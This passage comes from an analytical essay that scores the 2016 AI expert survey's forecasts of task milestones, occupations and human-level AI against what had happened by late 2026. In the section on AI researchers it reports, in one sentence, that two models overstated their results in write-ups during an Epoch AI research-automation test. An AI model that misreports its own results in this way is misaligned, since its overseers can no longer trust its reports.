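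| 40–50% | 12 | 48% | 8 (67%) | 12 (100%) |
| 55–90% | 7 | 67% | 2 (29%) | 6 (86%) |

On the strict count, the experts' 20–30% forecasts look about right, but they seem to have been overconfident about the seven tasks they put at 55–90%. AI had demonstrated only two of those seven, transcription and poker. It did much better on the tasks that they rated at 40–50%. Some of this could be bad luck, since the top group is so small, but five misses would be unusual if the forecasts had been right.

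On the generous count, however, AI did better than forecast in all four groups of tasks, and by a wide margin in the middle two. It had done, or could probably have done, eight of the nine tasks with forecasts of 20–30%, all except playing a randomly chosen computer game. The result for the top group was closest to its forecast, but on this count too, AI did less well there than on the tasks rated at 40–50%.

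The strict count suggests that the experts had the overall pace right but were confident about the wrong tasks, while the generous count suggests that they were too pessimistic about almost everything. The second description is probably more accurate because the survey defined success as feasibility, but it depends on 15 judgments about what a lab could have done.

Good calibration alone would not have shown that the experts could tell likely milestones from unlikely ones. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one becomes pope, but the forecast doesn't help identify him. Someone who gives five favorites, including the eventual winner, 10% each is less well calibrated but much more useful. Similarly, someone who gave all 32 milestones a 40% chance would look almost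 perfectly calibrated on the strict count, without knowing whether AI was more likely to write a quicksort program or a bestselling novel.

### The fields that ran ahead and behind

Grouping the milestones by subject shows where the experts' errors were. The expected number in each row is the sum of the ten-year medians.

| Field | Milestones | Expected | Reached, strict count | Reached, generous count |
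|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, including phone banking and explaining moves | 9 | 3.4 | 5 | 9 |
| Code, mathematics and physical laws | 5 | 1.3 | 2 | 5 |
| Images and speech | 5 | 2.4 | 3 | 5 |
| Games | 7 | 3.6 | 2 | 5 |
| Robots | 3 | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Songs and fiction | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 2 |

AI progressed faster than forecast in language and mathematics on both counts. The experts expected AI to have demonstrated about seven of the 19 milestones in the first three rows, and it had demonstrated ten. They expected about six of the other 13, and it had demonstrated three. These errors cancel almost exactly, which is why the overall forecast looked so accurate.

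Levermore had seen the same pattern by 2023, with text generation and coding ahead of the forecasts and games and robotics behind them, but was unsure whether it would last. The lead in language did last, and a new one appeared in mathematics. AI had reached neither the theorem milestone nor the Putnam milestone by early 2023, but the experts had not expected it to. They had thought it would take 10 years from the survey for the theorems to have even a 10% chance, and 15 years for the Putnam. They had given each only a 5% chance by mid-2026, and by that December AI had met the Putnam milestone and could probably meet the theorem one. Even people following the field closely underestimated this progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecast from that January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months the forecaster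 thought events had refuted it, although on closer inspection the case was less clear-cut.

Games are behind only on the strict count. The experts gave StarCraft 70% and Angry Birds 90%, and no lab has publicly met either milestone exactly as defined. If both were feasible, as seems likely, the experts were right about what labs could do, and the milestones remain unmet because labs chose to work on other things. The experts gave only 10% and 25% to the two games milestones still marked "not shown", so they recognized that learning from little experience would be hard.

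The robotics forecasts have the worst Brier score of any field on the strict count, 0.37. The experts expected 1.4 of the three robotics milestones to be met, which is close to the actual count of one. The score is poor because they thought laundry and LEGO were more likely than the race, which is the only one that counts as demonstrated. According to ScienceBlog, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that robots succeeded at only about 12% of real household tasks, such as folding laundry and washing dishes.

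## Forecasts near zero and near certainty

The 2016 survey's median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome is a *tail forecast*, meaning a probability of about 10% or less, or about 90% or more. Small differences between tail forecasts matter because people may prepare for a 5% risk and ignore a 0.5% one, but they barely affect the Brier score. If an event really has a 5% chance of happening, a forecast of 5% has an expected penalty of 0.0475. A forecast of 0.5%, which is too low by a factor of ten, has an expected penalty of 0.0495, only 0.002 higher.

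An average score can look good even when the forecasts near 0% or 100% are badly wrong. If someone gives 100 events a 5% chance each and 20 of them happen, the Brier score is 0.18. That beats the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time, even though the events happened four times as often as forecast. The error becomes obvious only when someone separates out these extreme forecasts and counts how many came true.

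### Four unlikely milestones

Four of the 32 milestones had a median ten-year chance of 10% or less: the Putnam competition and publishable theorems at 5% each, Go from few games at 10%, and a bestselling novel at 1%. On the strict count, AI reached only the Putnam milestone. The generous count also includes the theorems. Go from few games and the bestselling novel are still "not shown".

One success out of four is not remarkable. If the milestones were independent and the probabilities were right, the chance of at least one success would be

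$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.99 \approx 0.196,$$

or about one in five. Two successes are much harder to explain. The chance of exactly one is 18.2%, which leaves only 1.4% for two or more.

Both halves of the sample thought AI was very unlikely to meet the Putnam milestone as early as it did, so the low forecast did not depend on how the survey asked the question. People who gave dates put a 10% chance at 2031 and an even chance at 2051, according to AI Impacts, and AI met the milestone at the December 2025 contest. A straight line from zero in 2016 to 10% in 2031 gives a chance of about 6% by December 2025, and a smooth curve through all their dates gives closer to 1%.

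They disagreed about Go. The people who gave dates thought success was more likely than not within ten years, so the 10% figure is a poor guide to what the whole group believed. If Go is excluded, the chance of two or more successes among the other three milestones falls to about 0.3%, again assuming independence.

### One cause behind both mathematics milestones

That assumption is hard to defend, because both successes were in mathematics and largely came from the same kind of system. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 ranked first on every test in its comparison, including olympiad proofs and research-level questions, where it scored 74%. In May 2026, more than a month before the survey's ten-year period ended, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerned how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI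 (2026) describes the model as general-purpose and not trained specifically for mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the announcement "shook the mathematical world".

General-purpose models also did well on the Putnam. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 proved ten of the twelve problems in Rocq, a proof-checking language similar to Lean. Specialized work also mattered. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model designed for mathematical proofs that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the top human score was 90. Contest problems have known solutions, which research problems may not, so an AI system could in principle have met the Putnam milestone without coming close to the other milestone.

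We can calculate the effect of a shared cause by keeping each mathematics milestone at 5% and letting $k$ be the chance that AI reaches one given that it reaches the other. The chance of reaching both is then $0.05k$. The table treats Go and the novel as independent of mathematics and of each other.

| Chance of reaching one mathematics milestone, given the other | Chance of two or more successes among the four |
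|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 1.4% |
| 25% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 3.1% |
| 75% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 5.1% |

The bottom of the table is probably closer to the truth than the top. A machine that routinely proves publishable theorems would almost certainly do well on the Putnam, an undergraduate exam, so if the theorems have a 5% chance, the chance of reaching both milestones must be nearly 5%. But the Putnam also had only a 5% chance, so the two medians, taken at face value, imply that AI also proves publishable theorems in nearly every future in which it does well on the Putnam. Few respondents can have thought this through, since only about one in 80 would have seen both questions.

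Correlation cannot fully explain the result. The four probabilities add up to 0.21, which is the expected number of successes whether or not the milestones are correlated. The chance of two or more successes can be at most half of that, or 10.5%, because a higher chance would push the expected number above 0.21. The low forecasts therefore look too low on the generous count, though the evidence is weaker than the 1.4% figure suggests. They need not have been far off, since doubling all four probabilities would raise the chance of two or more successes to about 5%, even if the milestones were independent.

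### Nine milestones that should have been nearly certain

At the other end, the respondents who gave dates gave each of nine milestones a 90% chance of being feasible by mid-2026 or earlier. If those forecasts were right, about one of the nine should not have become feasible in time.

| Milestone | 90% chance by | Ten-year chance from the other half of the sample | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | Around the end of 2021 | 70% | Demonstrated |
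| Angry Birds | 2022 | 90% | Probably feasible |
| Grouping images of unseen objects | Around the end of 2022 | 50% | Demonstrated |
| Factoid questions | 2026 | 50% | Demonstrated |
| StarCraft II | 2026 | 70% | Probably feasible |
| Phone banking | 2026 | 40% | Probably feasible |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2026 | 40% | Probably feasible |
| Folding laundry | 2026 | 55% | Probably feasible |
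| Sorting long lists | 2026 | 50% | Probably feasible |

The strict count has six failures and the generous count has none. If the forecasts were accurate and the milestones independent, the chance of six or more failures would be about 1 in 16,000, and the chance of none would be 39%. Whether the forecasts look terrible or fine therefore depends on six disputed verdicts. Levermore accepted the sorting milestone in 2023, which would leave five failures on the strict count, still far more than the forecasts imply.

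The generous count is the better guide to feasibility. Four of the six disputed milestones are games or puzzles that labs have neglected, but companies have worked hard on the other two, phone banking and laundry, so the lack of a clear success there counts more against the forecasts. Even if both were still infeasible, that would be only two failures among nine 90% forecasts, and two or more would happen by chance about 23% of the time. Three or more would happen only about 5% of the time, so the forecasts would look clearly overconfident only if at least one of the neglected tasks were also infeasible.

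Some extra failures are likely in any case, because so few people gave dates for each task that a few optimists could make its 90% date years earlier. The nine earliest of the 32 dates will therefore include some that are early by chance.

The third column supports this. People who gave probabilities for the same nine tasks were much less confident. Their medians average 57%, which implies about four failures. Only Angry Birds was close to certain in both formats. Six failures would be far more than the people who gave dates expected, but only somewhat more than the others expected.

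### The early dates for human-level AI

Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, and the averaged curve from Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey reached 10% in 2025. Both dates have passed without human-level AI. In the earlier survey, the medians of the four groups ranged from 2020, for the Greek association, to 2024, for the highly cited authors. The 2016 curve reached 10% so soon partly because a minority of respondents gave very early dates. Among the 2016 respondents who gave dates, the median for a 10% chance was 2031. Among those who gave probabilities, the median was only 1% by 2026 and 10% by 2036.

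Comparing two forecasters shows how little the missed dates count against a 10% forecast. One who says 10% gives the event a 90% chance of not happening, and one who says 1% gives it a 99% chance of not happening. When it does not happen, the evidence favors the more skeptical forecaster by a ratio of only

$$\frac{0.99}{0.90} = 1.1.$$

Someone who trusted the two forecasters equally beforehand should now give the skeptic about 52% of the credence and the other 48%. Had human-level AI arrived, the ratio would have been ten to one in favor of the forecaster who said 10%. Low forecasts are hard to test because the usual outcome provides almost no evidence and the informative one is rare.

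If independent events each have a 10% chance of happening, it takes 22 of them before the chance that none happens falls below 10%. The dates that have passed provide far fewer tests than that, because they all concern nearly the same event. A machine that met the stricter 2016 definition would also have met the earlier one.

The missed date should not change the later part of the forecast much either. The averaged curve gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. Someone who believed it, and then learned only that nothing had happened by 2025, should revise the chance by 2061 to

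$$\frac{0.50 - 0.10}{1 - 0.10} \approx 0.44.$$

That is a fall of six percentage points. In practice, people also learned what AI could do by 2025, which is much better evidence of how far AI still was from human level than the fact that it hadn't reached that level.

### How many tail forecasts a good test needs

The 2016 survey has only four milestones with low forecasts, which is too few to reveal even a large error. If a forecaster's "5%" events really happen 5% of the time, there is an 81% chance that none of four independent events will happen. If they really happen 15% of the time, that chance is still 52%. With 60 events, the expected number would be three in the first case and nine in the second, and a simple count would tell the two cases apart about nine times in ten. These calculations assume independent events, but two of the survey's four milestones are closely linked.

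The results can suggest where to look for an error. One forecaster's later predictions also point to mathematics. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence chose five hard tasks, in mathematics, video games, event planning, film and game design, and gave AI about a 20% chance of doing each by the end of the year. By mid-August, AI seemed to have achieved one of them in spirit, a mathematics paper for a top journal. The forecasts implied about one success for the whole year. This fits the idea that forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics in particular, rather than giving probabilities that were too low for unlikely events in general, though these five tasks are no more conclusive than the earlier four.

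Nine more milestones reach their 90% dates in 2031, which will add to the near-certain forecasts that can be checked. AI has already demonstrated four of them: translation, the full set of Atari games, open-ended questions and the school essay. Two others, assembling any LEGO set and quickly learning a random game, are still "not shown". There will be no similar increase in forecasts near zero, because the lowest twenty-year median for any milestone was 20%.

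## How the wording of the question changed the answers

Grace and colleagues asked most of their 2016 respondents when machines would be able to do every task, which they called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They asked a smaller group when machines would be able to do every occupation, which they called full automation of labor. The median date for a 50% chance was 40 years away for HLMI and 90 years away for full automation. The survey also asked half the sample for dates and the other half for probabilities, which changed the answers too, though usually by less. Both effects can be partly tested against what had happened by 2026.

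### Every task and every occupation

Both questions used the same standard, that machines do the work better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 round, both also included an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption.

If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. Everything a nurse is paid to do, for example, is a task, including deciding which patient to see first and briefing the next shift. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people would therefore do all of a nurse's work that way too, and the same is true of any other job. Coordinating a set of narrow programs, each good at one task, is also a task, so on this definition machines would have to do that too.

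Full automation of labor therefore cannot come later than HLMI. If $T_L$ is the date of full automation and $T_H$ is the date of HLMI, then

$$T_L \le T_H, \quad \text{so} \quad P(T_L \le t) \ge P(T_H \le t) \ \text{ for every date } t.$$

At any date, the probability of full automation should be at least as high as the probability of HLMI, and could be somewhat higher because some tasks aren't part of any occupation. Respondents were randomly assigned one of the two questions, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs, and their medians should follow the same rule. The medians that AI Impacts published violate it at every point where they can be compared.

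| 2016 median answers | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 15 years | 40 years | 100 years | 1% | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |
| Full automation of labor | 50 years | 90 years | 200 years | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |
| The occupation each respondent named as among the last to be automated | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |

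Respondents rated the event that has to come first as a thousand times less likely to happen within twenty years than the event that has to come second.

In the averaged forecasts, Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years between the even-chance dates for HLMI and full automation in all three surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2060 and then to 2047. The date for full automation moved from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116, a shift of 48 years between two surveys about a year apart. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the plain medians for 2023 among people who named dates, which were 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation. Both are 20 years shorter than in 2016, so the gap between them stayed at 50 years.

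Articles that report a date from the surveys usually give only one of the two. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier one, and the seventh gave both.

### Why full automation came out later

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but readers can check some of the possible explanations against the published answers.

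One difference between the questions would make the later dates reasonable. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Someone who expected a world war or a collapse of research could consistently give a later date for full automation, where the question did not exclude such events. But the disruption would have to be almost certain. The chance of full automation within 20 years must be at least the chance of avoiding a disruption multiplied by the chance of HLMI if there is none:

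$$0.0001 \ge P(\text{no disruption}) \times 0.10.$$

Taken literally, the 2016 medians imply at most a 0.1% chance of getting through twenty years without a disruption. The 2023 medians, 2% for full automation and 30% for HLMI, imply a chance of at most about 7%. Hardly anyone can have believed the chance was that low in either year, so the possibility of disruption explains very little of the gap.

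Respondents may also have confused feasibility with adoption. The phrase "full automation of labor" suggests an economy in which nobody works, while "high-level machine intelligence" suggests a machine in a laboratory. In the preprint of their later paper, Grace and colleagues say this misreading seems possible based on their experience testing the questions, even though the instructions ruled it out.

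The answers about particular jobs are evidence against the idea that respondents were forecasting adoption. Those asked about full automation had just given dates for four occupations, and their median estimates for a 50% chance of automation were 10 years for truck drivers and 13.5 years for retail salespeople. A forecast of adoption would have to allow time for companies to replace their trucks and for governments to change the law, so ten years from 2016 is a forecast of what engineers could build. Some respondents may have switched to thinking about adoption at the last question, but that would mean they expected employers to keep hiring people for half a century after machines could do everything better and more cheaply.

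The order of the questions probably mattered more. Before giving a date for full automation, each respondent named an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated and gave a date for it. The last two rows of the table are almost identical, so most people seem to have used their answer about the hardest job to automate as their answer about all jobs. This is an anchoring effect, in that the earlier answer determined the later one. It is also the right way to answer, since full automation can't happen until the hardest job is automated. People asked about every task had no such prompt, and many may not have considered the hardest cases.

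Even with the prompt, the answers were not quite consistent. The median was 90 years for all occupations and 100 years for the single hardest one, but the date for all occupations cannot be earlier than the date for any one of them.

Asking people to name the hardest job cannot explain the whole gap, because part of it appeared before that question. The fourth occupation on the list was AI researcher, and its median was 50 years, ten years later than the other group's median for AI doing every task. Respondents asked about occupations gave a 1% chance that AI researchers could be automated within twenty years, while the other group gave HLMI a 10% chance. People also did not simply add years at each step. If they saw the occupations in the order AI Impacts lists them, their estimates fell from 30 years for surgeons to 13.5 for retail salespeople.

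The remaining explanation is that "task" and "occupation" make people think of different things. A task sounds short and well defined, like translating a page, while a job includes vague responsibilities that nobody writes down. Jobs and tasks really do differ. Epoch AI's *Challenges in Predicting AI Automation* notes that technology has dramatically changed what secretaries and software engineers do without automating either occupation entirely. In the essay *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a former AI Impacts employee weighs the possible causes and thinks the most likely one involves what people imagine a task to be.

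The survey answers do not fit well with one version of this idea, that people took "tasks" to mean only mental work and "occupations" to include physical work as well. If they had, the jobs they named as the last to be automated should have been mostly manual. In 2023 the most common categories were computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, the sciences, with 77, and healthcare, with 56, followed by management and the arts. Few of these respondents can have been thinking mainly of manual work. The 2016 respondents also expected robots to fold laundry within about six years, so they did not think physical work would take fifty years longer to automate than mental work.

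There is better evidence that people did not take "every task" literally. Among the 2016 respondents who gave dates, the median for an even chance of AI routinely proving publishable theorems was 50 years, ten years later than for HLMI. Proving theorems is a task that human workers do, so a machine that could do every task could do it too. Similarly, the 2023 survey put an even chance of HLMI at 24 years and of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, at 27. The essay on the gap points out that few people answered both of those questions, and that the prize problems might have been beyond humans too. People do publish theorems, so that last objection does not apply to the 2016 result. But only a small group gave dates for theorems, and the medians among people who gave probabilities were consistent, at 20% for theorems and 10% for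 HLMI within twenty years.

The essay also suggests that the narrow tasks on the survey served as examples, so that people took "every task" to mean "everything like these". In 2016, the questions about narrow tasks came after the one about HLMI, so they cannot have had this effect, and the word "task" alone must have led people to read the question that way.

The most likely explanation combines the last two. People asked about every task pictured ordinary, well-defined tasks, while people who had to name one of the hardest jobs to automate thought about the exceptions. If so, many of the HLMI dates are forecasts of something easier than HLMI as defined, and the dates for full automation are closer to answering what both questions literally asked.

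A direct test would be to ask the same people both questions, or to ask about full automation without the list of jobs. AI Impacts may already hold some evidence, because its 2022 questionnaire invited comments on how people had interpreted the full automation question right after asking it (AI Impacts, 2022). The group ran a fourth round in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" when its *FAQ* appeared.

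### Four occupations, ten years later

The respondents who were asked about full automation also gave ten-year probabilities for four whole jobs. By December 2026, machines were not clearly able to do any of the four better and more cheaply than people.

| Occupation | Even chance in | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Verdict | What machines could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 years | 50% | 75% | Not shown | Drive freight between depots on some highways |
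| Retail salesperson | 13.5 years | 30% | 60% | Not shown | Advise customers and take payment |
| Surgeon | 30 years | 5% | 20% | Not shown | Carry out parts of some operations on animals |
| AI researcher | 50 years | 0% | 1% | Not shown | Lead part of a company's research under supervision |

Trucking came closest to the forecast. In the spring of 2025, the American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in self-driving trucks. Within weeks, at the truck maker's request, it put an observer back in the driver's seat who was not supposed to drive. By January 2026 the trucks had covered about 250,000 miles this way. Another firm, Kodiak, had supplied driverless trucks that carry sand on private roads in the Texas oil fields.

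Driverless trucks handle long highway trips, the easiest part of a truck driver's job. People have usually driven the city streets at either end, and they still inspect the trucks, attach the trailers and secure awkward loads. Drivers also have to deal with snow, roadworks and blocked loading docks. Aurora lost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, mostly on development, so it is also unclear from its accounts whether a driverless truck is cheaper to run than one with a driver. Someone who equates truck driving with long highway trips could reasonably call automating it feasible, but the survey asked about truck drivers in general.

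Whether machines can replace retail salespeople depends on whether the job has to be done in a shop. Websites have sold goods without salespeople since the 1990s, and chatbots can now answer most questions a customer might ask about a camera or a mattress. If the job is only selling, machines may have been doing it for years. But respondents who gave replacement a 30% chance were presumably thinking of someone on a shop floor, who also fetches sizes from the stockroom, tidies shelves and notices shoplifters.

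In shops, automation has mostly replaced the cashier. Amazon's Go shops used cameras and sensors to charge customers as they walked out, but people still stocked the shelves, and in January 2026 the company announced that it would close the chain. In 2025, Anthropic tested the commercial side of the work by having Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude sold some items at a loss and gave away discounts, and people had to do the restocking. Newer models did better later that year. Robots still fold clothes more slowly than a store employee, and folding is only one part of the job.

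Surgeons control most surgical robots from a console, and the best-known exceptions are research systems. In July 2025 a team led from Johns Hopkins University reported that its robot had carried out one phase of gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting a duct and an artery, on eight organs from dead pigs. It completed all 17 steps each time without a person at the controls, though more slowly than a surgeon. Surgeons also deal with bleeding, movement and unusual anatomy in living patients, and they decide whether to operate at all. The 5% forecast therefore looks reasonable.

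For AI research, the median forecast was zero, so at least half of the respondents thought there was essentially no chance that machines could do their own job within ten years. They were right, but the job has changed faster than that answer suggests. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

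Leading a quarter of the work is far short of doing all of it, and some of the remaining parts are the hardest. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments to try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they already knew about the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

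So the verdict for AI researchers is "not shown", although the twenty-year forecast of 1% already looks far too low. The order of the four occupations may also be wrong, since respondents put AI researchers last, 20 years after surgeons. Later surveys narrowed that gap. Grace and colleagues report that the dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons were later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, while the date for AI researchers was earlier.

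The four ten-year probabilities add up to 0.85, so the respondents expected about one success and got none. If the forecasts were right and the occupations independent, the chance of none would be

$$0.50 \times 0.70 \times 0.95 \times 1.00 \approx 0.33.$$

An outcome that had a one-in-three chance is only weak evidence against the respondents' forecasts about whole jobs. On narrow tasks, respondents to the same survey expected AI to have reached about 13 of the 32 milestones, and it had reached 28 on the generous count. They underestimated AI on narrow tasks but not on whole jobs, where they may have been slightly too optimistic.

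Part of this is due to different standards. A milestone counted as feasible if a leading lab could build it within a year, while a job counted only if machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. But the record also supports the view that a job is much harder to automate than a list of its typical tasks suggests. If the people who gave the earlier date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were thinking of typical tasks, this is a reason for caution about that date.

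### The share of human tasks that AI can do

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked what share of human tasks AI could do, instead of asking about all tasks or all occupations. The median forecasts were 40% by 2023 and 60% by 2028.

Checking the 2023 figure would require a list of tasks and a way of counting them. The nearest thing to a list is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes roughly 19,000 tasks in about 900 occupations. It covers only American jobs, and many of its entries are broad. Counting is a bigger problem. The survey defined human tasks as the "unique tasks" that people are paid to do, which seems to mean that each counts once, however many people do it. A common task like scanning groceries would then count as much as a rare one like tuning church organs. If AI could do 60 out of 100 different tasks, but those 60 took up only 30% of paid working hours, the answer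 would be 60% counted by task and 30% counted by hours.

The survey asked what AI systems could do at the level of a typical human. Published estimates from around the right date don't measure this. In March 2023, researchers from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania estimated that a language model could help people do about 15% of American work tasks in half the time or less, at the same quality. With software built around the model, the share rose to roughly half. The survey's 40% lies between those figures, but they cover tasks that a person would still be doing with AI's help.

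Later tests show how much the results depend on the choice of tasks. GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests AI on computer-based tasks from 44 occupations. Each task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files. By December 2025, expert judges rated GPT-5.2's work at least as good as a professional's in about 71% of comparisons. Two months earlier, researchers from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety had given AI agents 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard that a client would accept. Models have improved a great deal since then, but these results came only two months apart, and neither test covered manual work.

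It is therefore unclear whether the 40% forecast was right, and the 60% forecast will be no easier to judge in 2028 unless someone first settles on a list and a method of counting. The answers varied so widely, even for 2018, that Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw "minimal value for quantitative forecasting" in them.

The same people also estimated when AI would be able to do half of all human tasks, and those dates do not quite match the shares of tasks they predicted. A steady rise from 40% in five years to 60% in ten would pass 50% after about seven and a half years, but the median respondent, when asked directly, gave AI an even chance of reaching 50% within ten years. The difference is small, and "ten years" was also a popular round answer in the 2016 survey.

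### Dates against probabilities

In the 2016 survey, forecasts for HLMI also depended on whether the question asked for dates or probabilities. People asked for dates put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away, while people asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years gave only 30%. AI Impacts had seen the same pattern when it tested its questions on members of the public, so it is not unique to experts. The pattern continued in later rounds. In 2023, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away when the question asked for dates and 34 years away when it asked for probabilities.

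Grace and colleagues found "no clear guidance" in the forecasting literature about which question format is more accurate, and averaged the answers from the two. We can now use the 32 milestones to test which format was more accurate.

Among people asked when each milestone would have an even chance of being reached, the median date was within ten years for 28 milestones. Among people asked for the probability of reaching each milestone within ten years, the median was 50% or more for only 16. But 15 of the first group's 28 dates were exactly ten years away, which implies no more than an even chance by then, so that group expected fewer than 28 successes.

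To compare the formats fairly, the dates have to be turned into ten-year probabilities. For 24 of the milestones, one of the three median dates is exactly ten years, so the probability can be read off directly. For three more (poker, Angry Birds and grouping images), the 90% date came earlier than that, and the calculation below uses 90%. The other five need a straight line between two points. For the school essay, with an even chance at 7 years and a 90% chance at 15, the line gives

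$$50\% + 40\% \times \frac{10 - 7}{15 - 7} = 65\%.$$

Respondents who were asked for the essay's ten-year probability gave a median of 25%.

| | People who gave dates | People who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones with at least an even chance within ten years | 28 | 16 |
| Expected number of successes | About 18 | About 13 |
| Brier score, strict count (13 reached) | 0.325 | 0.246 |
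| Brier score, generous count (28 reached) | 0.221 | 0.332 |

The dates did better on the generous count and the probabilities did better on the strict one. The dates did badly on the strict count mainly because respondents gave six milestones, including StarCraft and phone banking, a 90% chance of being achieved by 2026 or earlier, and nobody has publicly achieved them as worded. The probabilities did badly on the generous count because many of them were too low.

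The survey asked about feasibility, which supports using the generous count. If more than about 42% of the 15 "probably feasible" verdicts are right, the people who gave dates did better. If 75% are right, the expected score is 0.25 for the people who gave dates and 0.31 for the other group (lower is better). Asking for dates therefore probably worked better for these tasks, but a score of 0.25 is no better than giving every milestone a 50% chance.

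The dates also scored better because they were more optimistic, not because they reflected a better sense of which tasks were easier. Their ten-year probabilities average about 57%. Giving every milestone a 57% chance would have scored 0.20 on the generous count and 0.27 on the strict one, both better than the dates scored. The match between the two counts of 28 is also a coincidence. The four milestones without an even-chance date by 2026 were the newly found language, theorems, the Putnam and the bestselling novel. The four still marked "not shown" are Go from few games, the random game, LEGO and the novel, so only the novel is on both lists.

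Levermore found that asking for probabilities instead of dates did not always produce later forecasts, although AI Impacts had written that it "consistently" did. In a sample of ten milestones, Levermore counted five where the probabilities implied a later date, three where the formats agreed, and two where the probabilities implied an *earlier* date. The published medians suggest that one of the five, transcription, should have been counted as earlier, because people who gave probabilities thought it had a 65% chance within ten years, and people who gave dates thought it had an even chance. That makes four later, three the same and three earlier.

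Of the 24 milestones that can be compared without drawing a line, the probabilities people gave were more pessimistic than the dates they gave for 15, the same for five, and more optimistic for four: transcription, LEGO, imitating a singer, and the newly found language. The effect is common, but correcting every forecast by the same amount would be wrong.

The wording had the strongest effect where people had given early dates. For sorting long lists, people asked for dates gave 3 years for a 10% chance, 5 years for 50% and 10 years for 90%. People asked for probabilities gave a 50% chance within 10 years and a 90% chance within 20. One plausible reason is that people who name a date for an even chance then place the 10% and 90% dates too close to it. People asked for a probability may also stay near the middle of the scale when they are unsure.

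For the four occupations, the two formats gave nearly the same forecasts at ten years. Converted in the same way, the dates give a 50% chance for truck drivers, 34% for retail salespeople, 10% for surgeons and 4% for AI researchers. The people who gave probabilities put these at 50%, 30%, 5% and 0%. None of the four jobs had clearly become automatable by December 2026, so the lower forecasts from the probability format were slightly more accurate, but the difference is too small to matter. The formats differed more at longer range. For truck drivers, the dates imply a 90% chance by 2036, while the people who gave probabilities put it at 75%.

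## Combining many forecasts into one

The 2016 survey's best-known result is that machines have a 50% chance of doing every task within 45 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%, so the result may not match any one person's answer. Each step involved a choice, and other reasonable choices give different dates from the same answers.

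### From three answers to a curve

Simply averaging the years that people named would let a few very late answers swamp the rest, because respondents can't name a date before the survey but can name one thousands of years after it. Müller and Bostrom let respondents pick any year up to 5000. The median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2040, but the mean was 2081. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years. According to Adamczewski, the mean answer for an even chance of full automation of labor with that coding was about 784,000 years, and the median was 70.

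Taking the median of the years avoids this problem, but it cannot combine answers given as dates with answers given as probabilities. Using a full curve for each person makes this possible, because the curve gives a probability for every year, whichever question the person answered.

Grace and colleagues used gamma curves, which start at zero and climb towards 100%:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx.$$

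Here $t$ is the number of years from the survey. The scale $\theta$ stretches the curve along the time axis, the shape $k$ sets how abruptly it rises, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes it level off at 100%. Every respondent supplied three pairs of a time $t_i$ and a probability $p_i$. A computer then looks for the $k$ and $\theta$ that make the total squared error,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\bigl(F(t_i) - p_i\bigr)^2,$$

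as small as possible.

### Three invented experts

Suppose three experts, Ann, Bob and Carla, give dates for the same event. Their answers all lie close to gamma curves with $k = 3$, so fitting barely changes them. The last two rows show the three curves combined, the first using the mean of the probabilities at each year and the second using the median.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
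|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Bob | 16 years | 40 years | 80 years |
| Carla | 41 years | 100 years | 199 years |
| Mean of the three curves | 7 years | 36 years | 136 years |
| Median of the three curves | 16 years | 40 years | 80 years |

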